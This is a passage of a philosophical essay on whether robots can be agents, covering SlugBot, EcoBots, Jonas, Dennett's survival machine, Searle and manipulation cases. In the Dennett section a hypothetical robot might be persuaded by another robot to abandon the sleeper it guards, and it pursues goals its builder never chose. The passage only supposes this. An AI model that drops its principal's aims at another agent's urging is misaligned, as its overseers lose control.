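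The builders also had a practical reason for counting energy as part of autonomy. A robot that feeds itself has to divide its time between working and eating, and must return to feed before its battery runs out. An owner who charges a robot makes those decisions for it. Yet the University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, a web page about the project, makes an exception for smart missiles, satellites and torpedoes, which carry enough fuel to complete their missions, even though people supply that fuel. The builders apparently cared most about whether a machine could operate without help once it had set off.

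The builders named their robot SlugBot. Slugs made good prey because they are slow and fairly large, and have no shell or skeleton. They are also a serious pest, and a field of winter wheat can hold up to 200 per square metre. Slugs come out mainly at night, so the robot would hunt then and rest during the day. Driving over soft ground uses a lot of energy, so the builders gave SlugBot a 1.5-metre arm on a turntable, which let it search about seven square metres without moving its wheels.

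An image sensor captured images of the ground under red light, which makes plants look dark but slugs and stones look bright. To tell slugs from stones, the software picked out the largest bright patch, drew a square around it with sides as long as the patch, and measured how much of the square the patch filled. A slug 32 millimetres long and 6 millimetres wide fills about 19 per cent of its square, while a round stone fills about 79 per cent. This test works whichever way the slug is pointing, although a curled-up slug could presumably be mistaken for a stone.

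Accounts differ on how well SlugBot hunted. According to the University of the West of England's page *SlugBot*, by May 2001 the robot could find slugs and "almost collect" them while ignoring stones, but these tests used a plastic slug in a laboratory set up to resemble a field. The same page says the gripper could not pick anything out of a deep dip in the ground and the robot could not navigate back to a base. However, Kelly and Melhuish (2001), in *SlugBot*, reported trials in which it hunted and caught slugs in field-like conditions, and The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* also says it captured them.

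SlugBot never ran on energy from slugs. It was meant to deliver its catch to a stationary digester, where microbes would turn the slugs into gas. A fuel cell would turn the gas into electricity, and the robot would come back to recharge. According to The Engineer, this system was never going to produce enough energy for the robot to work on its own. Another problem was that microbes living on so much meat would also need "a bit of starch, or the odd leaf", as Chris Melhuish, one of SlugBot's creators, explained in Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land*.

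SlugBot therefore hunted on batteries, just as the hunting robot does. If the digester had worked, the arm would still have swept the ground in the same way, and the software would have distinguished slugs from stones by the same test. If SlugBot was not acting when it reached for a slug, it is hard to see how a working digester elsewhere on the farm could have made the same reach an action.

### Eight dead flies

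The Bristol group then turned to the microbial fuel cell, which needs no separate stage for making gas. Bacteria in a closed chamber break down food, and some of the electrons they release pass to an electrode. The electrons then flow through a circuit to a second electrode and can do work along the way. At the second electrode they combine with oxygen and with hydrogen ions that have crossed a membrane to form water.

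Stuart Wilkinson in Florida had already built a robot that ran on refined sugar and bacteria, and the Bristol group's EcoBot-I also ran on sugar. Its successor, EcoBot-II, could use raw food such as dead flies and rotten fruit. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a disc 27 centimetres across, with eight fuel cells around its edge. Its two light sensors were cross-wired to its two motors, as in Braitenberg's Vehicle 2b, so it steered towards a lamp.

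Each cell produced about 20 millionths of a watt, far too little to keep the motors running, so the cells charged a bank of capacitors, which store electricity. When the charge reached an upper threshold, the robot rolled towards the lamp for two or three seconds, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. It stopped and waited when the charge fell to a lower threshold. The table gives results for runs in which the cells took oxygen from the air.

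| Food | Energy in the food | Distance | Time | Energy the robot got from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 3,400 joules | 50 cm | 15.3 hours | 2.4 joules |
| Rotten peach | 330 joules | 50 cm | 7.7 hours | 2.4 joules |
| Flies | 676 joules | 50 cm | 6.2 hours | 2.7 joules |
| Flies, run until exhausted | 701 joules | about 2 m | 264 hours | 9.5 joules |

For the long runs, the researchers put one fly in each cell. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, reports that the robot ran for 11 days on average and covered 2 metres, or about 18 centimetres a day. The best run lasted 12 days and covered 2.15 metres. Melhuish and colleagues write that the robot moved about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but their table records 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three quarters.

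An ordinary AA battery holds about 15,000 joules, roughly 1,600 times what EcoBot-II got from its eight flies, according to figures in the University of the West of England's *Energy Autonomy*. The fuel cell's advantage is that it can keep producing electricity for as long as its bacteria stay alive.

People did for the robot much of what an animal does for itself. They put the flies in the cells, moistened the outer electrodes by hand once a day for about the first five days, and added rainwater. The robot could not catch food or get rid of waste. Moving brought it no food, since there were no flies at the lamp.

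EcoBot-III (2010) came closer to feeding itself. It had 48 fuel cells in two tiers and an artificial gut. In its test it travelled along a steel track in a heated enclosure, collecting waste water for its bacteria and tap water for its electrodes. Every 24 hours a pump that worked much like a colon squeezed the undigested sediment out into a litter tray. The design included a fly lure that used scent and ultraviolet light, but the robot ran on sludge (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, *EcoBot-III*, 2010). It lasted seven days before a mechanical failure meant someone had to intervene.

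None of the Bristol robots both hunted and got fuel. SlugBot got no fuel from the prey it hunted, and EcoBot-III didn't have to hunt because its food was at a fixed place on the track. Other engineers, however, have built robots that drain power from other robots.

### Three complaints about a battery

The objection that a robot's energy comes from outside might mean that the energy arrives while the robot is moving, as it does for a toy car that draws current from its track. The hunting robot carries its energy with it, so this objection does not apply, and its chase counts as active by the 1943 definition. The objection does apply to a soaring bird, which stays up on rising air. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), use a gliding bird to argue against defining action by what supplies the energy. The bird steers with slight movements of its wings while the wind carries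 it, so it would be strange to say that it starts to act only when it flaps.

Another objection is that somebody else filled the battery. This is true of the hunting robot, but it is equally true of a hospital patient who gets all his food through a tube. A nurse decides what goes into the tube and when, and the patient does nothing to obtain it. Yet if he writes a letter to his sister, he is still the one writing it.

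By this standard, a solar-powered Mars rover would also have a better claim to act than the patient. Melhuish and colleagues mention the rover Spirit as a robot that gets its energy from its environment. Suppose two copies of the hunting robot have equally full batteries, one because its owner plugged it in and the other because it found its own way to a charger, as Walter's tortoises did. If they meet the same mouse in the same position, they will chase it in the same way. Who filled the battery affects how long a robot can manage without help, but it seems to make no difference to whether the robot is acting now.

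The remaining objection is that the robot's energy does not rebuild the robot. A bird's food becomes muscle and feathers, and the patient's liquid feed repairs his skin and gut lining even though a nurse delivers it. The charge in the hunting robot's battery turns its wheels, which wears them out, and none of it goes into making new ones.

| Case | Does the energy arrive during the movement? | Did someone else fill the store? | Does the energy rebuild the thing? |
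|---|---|---|---|
| A soaring bird | Mostly | No | Yes |
| A tube-fed patient writing a letter | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hunting robot chasing a mouse | No | Yes | No |
| EcoBot-III collecting waste water | No | Partly, since people stocked the food supply | Only its bacteria |

Only the complaint about rebuilding separates the bird and the patient from the hunting robot. It has the right form to pick out organisms, because an organism uses energy to maintain its own body. EcoBot-III is an awkward case because it contains living bacteria, which use part of their food to grow and repair themselves, but none of that food repairs the robot's pumps or wires.

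This does not show that rebuilding is what makes something an agent. A candle flame keeps itself going by using its energy to melt the wax that fuels it, yet nobody thinks it acts. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for action, and the sceptic still has to show that action requires it.

### Food is not just fuel

Hans Jonas, who had attacked the cybernetic account of purpose in 1953, tried to show why self-maintenance matters in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought it was a mistake to regard food as the body's fuel. An engine burns petrol and remains the same engine, apart from some wear, whereas food becomes part of the body that eats it, while older material breaks down and leaves. For Jonas, the body therefore exists at each moment only because this exchange has kept going, so metabolism is not something a finished body does to get power.

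A living thing thus has to keep doing something to exist at all. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because a living thing is free of any particular bits of matter and can outlast all of them, but always needs to find more. In *Deriving “Ought” from “Is”*, Farrell (2010) explains the idea as meaning that organisms are arrangements of matter with interests of their own and some freedom to satisfy them. On this reading, life serves no purpose beyond itself, but every living thing has the purpose of surviving.

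In a 1968 paper, Jonas drew a similar contrast about identity: a manufactured object counts as one thing over time because people treat it as one, whereas an organism's identity belongs to the organism itself. If the hunting robot's owner gradually replaces its wheels, motors and sensors, people can decide whether to call it the same robot. A cat also replaces much of her material over the years, but she is still the same cat without anyone having to decide it.

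This clarifies Jonas's earlier claim that a torpedo's miss is a failure only for the people who fired it. If the hunting robot runs out of mice and finds no charger, it stops. But its owner can leave it in a cupboard for a year, recharge it, and it will chase mice as before. A cat that goes without food for a year dies. Catching prey can therefore be good for the cat regardless of what anyone else wants from her.

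Jonas also held that all organisms have some degree of inner life, but his point about survival does not depend on this.

### Three conditions and a robot with a gut

Barandiaran and colleagues turned this line of thought into three conditions for agency, none of which refers to inner life.

*Individuality* requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by making its own membrane, but a gas in a bottle does not, because only the bottle holds it together.

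*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system, and not just its environment, alter how the two affect each other. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air much like someone who falls, and gravity pulls both down, but the diver started the descent by jumping. The system only has to make such changes sometimes, so the gliding bird meets the condition even though it supplies little of the energy for its flight.

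*Normativity* requires that the changes serve a norm that comes from the system itself, so that they can succeed or fail by its own standard. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the person's body but serve no such norm, so they are not actions. A kitten that warms up against its mother benefits by its own standard, but the mother is the one doing something.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions make the bacterium, it controls how it swims, and swimming helps to keep the reactions going. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent more generally as a network of processes that support one another, each of which would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help to maintain it. Metabolism is the clearest case, but the definition does not require it. A self-sustaining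 pattern of habits or brain activity might qualify, and so might something that is not alive.

EcoBot-II does badly on individuality. Its bacteria maintain themselves, but they do not hold the robot together, and its plastic body would last for years without them. EcoBot-III does better if one looks at its processes instead of its parts. Its pumps supply the bacteria with food, and the bacteria supply the pumps with electricity, so each process would stop without the other. But this loop does not produce the pumps, and when one broke, the robot could not repair it.

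Both robots arguably show interactional asymmetry. EcoBot-II's circuit turned it towards the lamp, which changed how much light reached its sensors. EcoBot-III travelled to its food, although a track fixed its route. However, Barandiaran and colleagues also require the whole system to regulate the interaction. If a subsystem follows a fixed rule whatever state the rest of the system is in, they count it as a constraint imposed from outside. A voltage threshold chosen by an engineer looks like such a constraint. But they admit they have not settled how to treat animal reflexes, which can also work independently of the rest of the animal.

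Normativity separates the two robots most clearly. Moving towards the lamp did nothing to keep EcoBot-II running, so it could succeed only by the researchers' standard. If EcoBot-III failed to reach its waste water, its bacteria would starve, the electricity would fail and the pumping would stop. This would count as a failure whatever the researchers wanted, because the loop would end. EcoBot-III therefore comes closer to being an agent than EcoBot-II does, and much closer than the hunting robot, whose motors merely switch off when it touches a mouse.

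But if a loop of processes is enough for individuality, Walter's tortoise may qualify too. It needed charge to drive, and it had to drive to its hutch to recharge. When its battery ran low, it changed its response to light in a way that kept this cycle going. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock would be just as good a candidate. Requiring the loop to make the parts as well as run them would exclude these machines, but it would also exclude EcoBot-III. It would even exclude some of the non-living agents that the definition was meant to allow, because a self-sustaining habit does not make the body that has it.

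### Making oneself

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all, because people supply its instructions, objectives and data. An organism, by contrast, is autopoietic, meaning that it makes itself. A cell makes its own proteins and fats, assembles them, and maintains the conditions in which they work. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. On Jaeger's view, running an algorithm in a robot's body would not make it an agent, because the robot does not make itself either.

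Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A thing is an agent only if it sets goals of its own.
2. A thing sets goals of its own only if it makes itself.
3. Algorithms, including those that control robots, do not make themselves.
4. Therefore algorithms are not agents.

When Jaeger says that a bacterium "sets" the goal of staying alive, he means only that the goal follows from how the bacterium is organised, not that the bacterium thinks about what to aim at. This makes the first premise easier for simple organisms to satisfy, but the second premise then needs more support. Self-manufacture may well be one way for a thing to have a goal that nobody gave it, but Jaeger still has to show that it is the only way. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose work he draws on, deliberately allow for other ways.

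Jaeger also uses the contrast to predict that algorithms are very unlikely to attain general intelligence, but that is a separate question from whether they are agents. A machine could solve every problem people gave it and still be working entirely on their behalf. By Jaeger's definition, a bacterium is an agent even though it can solve very few problems.

### Mattering and moving

A critic can accept Jonas's account of the cat's stake in the mouse and still deny that this stake is relevant to whether the cat acts. If the hunting robot could turn each mouse it caught into new wheels and motors, catching mice would matter to its survival. But it would still turn towards a mouse in exactly the same way, using the same sensors and circuit. The change seems to make the chase worthwhile without affecting whether the robot is the one carrying it out.

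An animal can also act while some of its body's self-repair is interrupted. To study memory, neuroscientists have given rats drugs that temporarily block most protein production in the brain. The rats still moved about and learned tasks, though they tended to forget them later. A defender of Jonas would reply that a rat is still the kind of thing that makes itself, even if a drug interrupts some of that work. This is reasonable, but the defender would then be conceding that an action need not draw on any rebuilding going on at the time, and that what matters is the kind of thing the rat is.

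Some actions also work against self-maintenance. Someone on hunger strike refuses food on purpose. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and soon die, while males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice in nature as serving the survival of offspring or relatives. That may explain the antechinus, but then the goal is no longer the individual's own upkeep, which was supposed to be the source of its goals. For the hunger striker, Barandiaran and colleagues can appeal to norms that sustain a way of life rather than a metabolism. But if such norms are enough, a machine might have them without being able to rebuild its body.

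Some critics in evolutionary biology reject the idea that every organism is an agent as empty, because it yields no predictions that biologists could test. They argue that natural selection explains why a bacterium has a mechanism for swimming towards food, and feedback explains how the mechanism works, so calling the bacterium an agent explains nothing further. Human beings, and perhaps some other animals with complex nervous systems, can also represent goals in their minds.

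The critics also raise their own version of the equilibrium problem posed by marbles and pendulums. Multicellular organisms reliably approach death from many different starting points, but nobody thinks death is their goal. The critics also don't accept that bacteria must have a little agency because people evolved from simpler creatures. Birds evolved from dinosaurs without wings, and saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing.

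This criticism is stronger against agency as a tool for biologists than against the philosophical question. It is not obvious that an experiment could settle whether a cat acts when she pounces, and a distinction can be real without yielding new predictions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still defends an account that runs from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, with goals replacing equilibria along the way.

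But if the critics are right, the sceptic about robots has put the boundary in the wrong place. A bacterium that rebuilds itself would be no more of an agent than EcoBot-III, and the cat would be an agent only if she could represent her goal. The hunting robot would not be an agent, even if it lived on mice, because its circuit represents no goal.

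## A survival machine with its builder's goals

An engineer could answer the complaint that the hunting robot's circuit represents no goal by storing a description of a mouse in it. The objection that the robot's goals are derived from its builder would remain, because the engineer would have chosen what to store. Dennett thought that this objection, if it worked, would also show that we have no goals of our own.

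### Quarters and balboas

An American drinks machine has a device that accepts quarters. When a coin of the right weight, size and metal drops in, the device goes into a state that means, roughly, "this is a quarter". A metal slug can affect the mechanism in the same way and put it into the same state. We say the device has made a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

Dennett imagines moving the device to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot distinguish them. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, a US quarter now counts as a slug and accepting one is a mistake, even though the inside of the device has not changed.

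Philosophers say a state has "intentionality" if it is about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The coin device has derived intentionality, since its states are about quarters only because of what people want from it. Many philosophers think human minds have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else's purposes. The hunting robot's goal looks derived, like the coin device's intentionality. If its owner lends it to a neighbour to find an escaped hamster, touching a mouse becomes a mistake, although the circuit is the same.

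Dennett offered the coin device to the philosopher Jerry Fodor as a simple example of error. Fodor answered that it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett wondered whether anyone could say this of every possible artefact, and imagined a far more capable one.

### Asleep until 2401

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to lie in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, and you cannot count on your descendants to look after it. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but it could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. Dennett compares this fixed capsule to a plant. The alternative, which resembles an animal, is a giant robot that can carry the capsule away from danger and look for new sources of energy.

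Since you will be unconscious, the robot will have to make its own plans. Other people may have the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for energy, fresh water and lubricants, and work out when an alliance is worth the risk. It will need to keep track of its own internal states, and it could probably report on them in conversation. It will serve its ultimate goal of keeping you alive by setting lesser goals that you never thought of. Some of these may take a century to achieve, and some may be foolish. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you for some other cause.

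Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot merely seems to plan and decide. Dennett replies that our own situation is much the same. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, which cannot find food or avoid danger themselves. Applied to goals, the argument runs:

1. If a thing has its goals because they helped it to serve something else's survival, those goals are only derived.
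2. The survival machine has its goals because they help it to keep the sleeper alive.
3. Human beings have their basic goals because those goals helped their ancestors to pass on genes.
4. Therefore the survival machine's goals and our own are both only derived.
5. Human beings are agents.
6. Therefore a thing can be an agent even if its goals are only derived.

The first premise is the sceptic's own reason for denying that the robot has goals, so a sceptic needs a better reason to escape the conclusion. Dennett accepts that our intentionality is derived but says it is still real. He writes that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

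The argument that our goals serve our genes does not require people to share the purpose that explains those goals. Hardly anyone eats or falls in love for the sake of genes. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The other chicks would compete for food, but the cuckoo surely has no inkling of this reason. Likewise, the survival machine could spend a decade looking for fuel without representing the sleeper. People can also act against the interests of their genes, for example by using contraception.

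The argument removes one objection to machine agency, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is an agent. The hunting robot's goal may be no more derived than our own goals, but the robot cannot plan, form alliances or change its mind.

### Thirsty lawns

Searle rejects the comparison between people and artefacts. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he separates intrinsic features of the world, which exist independently of any observer, from features that exist only relative to observers. The thirst of a man who has had nothing to drink all day is intrinsic. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When we call a dry lawn thirsty, we are speaking figuratively. The lawn does not want anything, so it has only what Searle calls as-if intentionality.

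Searle thinks an automatic door doesn't literally know when to open, and that we find it natural to say it "knows" because tools are extensions of our purposes. On this view, the hunting robot wants the mouse only in the figurative sense that a lawn wants water.

Searle's best-known argument tries to show that more programming would not give a machine intentional states. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with each other. He answers questions as well as a native speaker would, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle then puts the room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols come from a camera and some of the man's replies move the robot's limbs. The man knows none of this, and Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states. If the man were running the survival machine, he might move it out of the way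 of a motorway without knowing the motorway was there.

The obvious reply is that the man is only one part of the robot, and a single nerve cell in a person's brain doesn't know about motorways either. Searle had answered a similar reply by imagining that the man memorised all the rules, so that the whole system was inside him. Searle claimed that the man would still understand no Chinese. Whichever side is right, the argument does not depend on who chose the robot's goals, because the man would understand just as little if the rule book had been produced by chance. Searle's objection applies to all programs, so it gives someone who thinks programs can produce understanding no further reason to care who wrote them.

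In 1985 the philosopher Fred Dretske made a related claim that even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked something essential to rational agency, because they had no access to what their symbols meant. He distinguished this from lacking a particular ability, since he could not speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium but was still a rational agent. If a symbol's meaning depends entirely on what its users intend, that meaning makes no difference to what the machine does with the symbol.

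This complaint is more specific than the complaint that somebody else designed the machine. The hunting robot's wheels respond to a reading in the same way whether it is about a mouse, a hamster or nothing. But if a woman believes that there is a mouse under the sink, what she believes helps to explain why she looks there. Dennett replies that the meaning of her belief depends on natural selection's "purposes", just as the meaning of the robot's reading depends on its owner's. Dretske's question was whether meaning helps to explain behavior, and this reply addresses only where meaning comes from.

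Still, his complaint is more convincing against the hunting robot than against the survival machine. If the survival machine crosses a desert because its records show fuel on the other side, the content of those records seems to explain the journey much as the woman's belief explains her search. Dretske himself allowed that a machine could acquire meanings of its own through learning.

### A designer with nothing in mind

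Dennett's comparison has a weak point. The sleeper wanted to be alive in 2401 and built the robot for that purpose, but natural selection does not want anything. A goal can be derived only from somebody who had a purpose, so a sceptic can deny that the third premise parallels the second.

Fodor went further and denied that nature literally selects. According to Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Fodor claimed that only minds can select, and that Darwin's comparison of nature with animal breeders was therefore misleading. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, Fodor (1996) also argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from the kind of purpose Dennett finds in evolution.

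Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but argues that it can still favour a trait for one of its effects rather than another. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic noise, but they spread because of the pumping. That gives them a purpose nobody had in mind. In *Granny versus mother nature*, his reply to Fodor, Dennett says the chief beauty of Darwin's vision is that it explains how meaning can come, in small steps, from what has no meaning. If our purposes derive from selection, the derivation can stop there, because selection did not get its purposes from anything else.

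Dennett's version of this answer has the drawback of leaving our goals partly up to an interpreter. When two accounts of what a trait is for are equally well supported, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right, and he says the same about what our thoughts mean. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who explains minds by natural selection, traces a disagreement with him to this point in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. She says Dennett finds room for interpretation in every purpose because he treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance. One can therefore accept that selection gave us our goals without accepting that what they are depends partly on an interpreter.

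The robot's goals could be its own even if they came from us. Suppose the sceptic is right that selection has no purposes, so that our goals are the first in the chain. It would still be strange if a process with no purposes could give a creature goals of its own while an engineer with purposes could not do the same for a machine. The sceptic might answer that the engineer already has the goal, so there is no need to credit it to the machine as well. But two things can have the same goal. If a grandfather who loves chess teaches his granddaughter to love it too, her love of chess is her own, even though he wanted her to have it.

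In a story by Alfred Mele, retold in De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. The past and the laws of nature determine everything in her universe, and she knows both in full. She uses this knowledge to create a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is morally responsible for what he does, but it is a premise of the story that he does it, even though Diana created him only to serve her purpose.

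A sceptic could say that Ernie acts because he is a living human being, whatever Diana intended. That may be so, but then his agency depends on his biology and not on whether he had a designer. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* distinguishes guided missiles, whose goals are derivative because designers set them, from organisms, whose goals are intrinsic. This distinction runs into the same difficulty. Fulda's example is a cheetah that would have followed a gazelle whichever way it turned. The hunting robot does the same with its mouse, so the difference cannot lie in the pattern of the chase. If it lies in how an organism maintains itself, then a bacterium designed from scratch in a laboratory to clean up oil would have intrinsic goals, even though it had designers.

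### A toy car and a Mars rover

Sceptics might stop objecting to where a machine's goals come from and object instead to how much its design determines. Berkich considers this objection and distinguishes original from derived agency, just as philosophers distinguish original from derived intentionality. He says that to show no machine can be an original agent, a sceptic must find a property that every original agent has and no machine could have.

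The candidate he takes most seriously comes from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that computers cannot act:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires a first-person perspective, because it means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing the thought.
3. Machines cannot have a first-person perspective, because they only apply rules to information, and no amount of information about oneself in the third person compels one to think "that is me".
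4. Therefore machines cannot be agents.

Oedipus shows what she meant. He could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer himself.

Berkich attacks the second premise and sets aside the problem of machine consciousness. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree". He climbs because he believes that climbing will get him away from the tiger. This requires some way of representing himself, but not the self-conscious thought that Baker required. Baker herself later came to think that infants and animals have a rudimentary first-person perspective, which is enough for a minimal kind of agency. A dog who wants a bone she buried goes to the place and digs, without any concept of herself.

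Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming was too narrow. He compares that picture to a wind-up toy car that came with a set of plastic discs. Each disc had notches around its edge, and a lever turned the wheels whenever it met a notch, so whoever cut the disc had decided the whole route. But one could put an echo-locator on the front of the car and have new notches cut in the disc when the car approached an obstacle. The car would then be using information that the disc's maker never had.

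The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity did something similar. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes by slope and obstacles, and picked one. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention-formation, and adds that showing a machine can have beliefs and desires at all would take further argument.

The rovers are good evidence that a machine's designer need not have decided everything it does, but they don't answer the objection about goals, because people on Earth chose the destinations. A rover could find its own way to a rock but could not decide that the rock wasn't worth visiting. This inability to reject a goal may be what really bothers people about programmed goals, and it is a different complaint from objecting to who programmed them.

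### Choosing a goal and being stuck with it

Whether someone else chose a system's goal is a separate question from whether the system can now revise it. The sleeper chose the survival machine's goal, but another robot might talk the machine out of it. Conversely, a mother may be unable to stop caring about her baby, although nobody chose this goal for her. Mele calls a value unsheddable during a period if, roughly, the person can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it in that time. When the mother gets up at night to feed the baby, she is certainly acting, so being unable to revise a goal does not prevent someone from acting on it.

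| Case | Did someone else choose the goal? | Can the agent or machine revise it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hunting robot | Yes | No |
| The survival machine | Yes, to begin with | Yes, as Dennett describes it |
| A mother caring for her baby | No | No |
| A trained sheepdog | Largely | Hardly |
| A soldier under orders | Yes | Yes, by refusing |
| A person with implanted values | Yes | Perhaps in time |

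The sheepdog is a useful test because much of what she does serves human purposes. Over many generations, shepherds bred dogs to stalk and circle sheep without killing them, and her trainer taught her to go left at one whistle and right at another. She cannot ask whether herding is worthwhile. Yet she adjusts to sheep her shepherd has not noticed, and she may ignore the whistle if she sees a rabbit. Like Baker's dog with the bone, she acts from her own point of view.

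It is very hard to believe that a wolf stalking a sheep is acting but a sheepdog doing nearly the same thing is not. Yet that would follow if a goal that people chose could not be the dog's own. We don't hold the dog morally responsible if a sheep breaks its leg, but her training isn't the reason, because we wouldn't hold the wolf responsible either.

Suppose an officer orders a soldier to blow up a bridge. The soldier did not choose the goal, but he works out where to put the explosives, knows what he is doing, and could explain why. This is intentional action in the strong sense. The order may affect his responsibility, however. Under the principles that the United Nations drew from the Nuremberg trials, a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was in fact possible, so the source of the goal is not an excuse by itself.

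If the officer threatens to shoot the soldier, most people would say that the soldier acts less freely and may deserve to be excused. Frankfurt disagreed about the freedom. He held, in a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, that how freely a person acts to escape an injury does not depend on where the conditions behind the choice came from. But on either view the soldier blows up the bridge, because we can excuse him only for something he did.

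### Sally's new values

In the hardest human cases, somebody else changes what a person cares about. Mele describes Chuck, who enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had some reservations about cruelty, and he freely worked to get rid of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her values perfectly, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon.

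Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killings and Sally is not responsible for hers. Philosophers use such cases in arguments about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future:

1. A manipulated person such as Sally is not free or responsible.
2. No difference that matters to freedom or responsibility separates her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
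3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic world are not free or responsible either.

Philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism have two main replies. One is that Sally is responsible. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* takes this view, arguing that how a person came by her values is largely irrelevant. The other is to find a difference, for example that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to control how her values change. That proposal is hard to apply to Ernie, because Diana did all her work before he had any abilities to bypass.

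In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada reports that incompatibilists, who think freedom is incompatible with determinism, and compatibilists, who think the two are compatible, mostly share the intuition that manipulation makes people unfree, but disagree about why. Incompatibilists point to the manipulated person's lack of ultimate control, while many compatibilists point to the damage that manipulation does to the person's mind and will.

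None of this is a reason to deny that Sally acts. She thinks about whether to kill George, makes a plan and carries it out. The case is puzzling only because she does so much of what a murderer does. If the psychologists had controlled her muscles directly, nobody would need a theory of responsibility to explain why she was not to blame.

Manipulation can also threaten agency if the manipulators control enough of what a person thinks and does. In a case by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill someone called White. Plum still reasons and decides. But if the scientists selected each thought and movement as it came, he would be like a robot that its owner steers by radio. Their control of his movements would threaten his agency even if the goal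 had been his own all along.

Another variation has no manipulator. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, but a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight in the same way, and she too kills her neighbour. If Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, then the problem with Sally's new values cannot be simply that another person chose them.

We can make the same change to the robot. Suppose a power surge crossed the wires of Braitenberg's coward, so that it now chases what it used to avoid. No designer chose this goal, so the objection from derived goals doesn't apply. But its circuit is as simple as the hunting robot's, and it is just as unable to give up the chase, so it seems to have no better claim to act.

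## Predator robots that evolve or learn to hunt

Since the 1990s, engineers have made robots that evolve or learn their own hunting strategies. Nobody wrote these strategies, and the robots use them because they worked. A power surge could also leave a robot with a goal that nobody chose, but it would cross the robot's wires whether or not that helped it catch mice. If a hunting robot fails to act only because somebody else wrote its strategy, robots that evolve or learn to hunt should have a better claim to be acting.

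### Predators and prey in a white arena

The best-known examples come from Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi, who evolved predator and prey robots against each other in the late 1990s. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada describe a version with two small wheeled robots in a square arena, 47 centimetres across, with high white walls. Each robot had eight infrared sensors, which could detect a wall from about 3 centimetres away and another robot from about 1 centimetre away. The predator also had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey had no camera but could move twice as fast, and it carried a black post that the predator could see from anywhere in the arena when facing it.

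The camera's view had five sectors, each with a unit that switched on when the prey appeared there. These units and the infrared sensors fed directly into two motor units, one for each wheel. The layout is like that of Braitenberg's vehicles, but with more connections. A string of bits, rather than a designer, set how strong each connection was and whether it sped a wheel up or slowed it down. The string was 160 bits long for a predator and 110 for a prey.

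A computer held 20 strings for predators and 20 for prey, and loaded them into the two robots a pair at a time. A trial ended when the predator hit the prey or after 500 control cycles, about 35 seconds. If the hit came at cycle 100, the prey scored 100/500, or 0.2, and the predator scored 0.8. Each string faced the best opponents from recent generations, and the computer averaged its scores. The best four strings on each side then produced five offspring each. The program swapped sections between some of the offspring and flipped each bit with a probability of 5 per cent, which changed about eight bits in a predator's string. Twenty-five generations took about 40 hours, and a cable powered the robots throughout.

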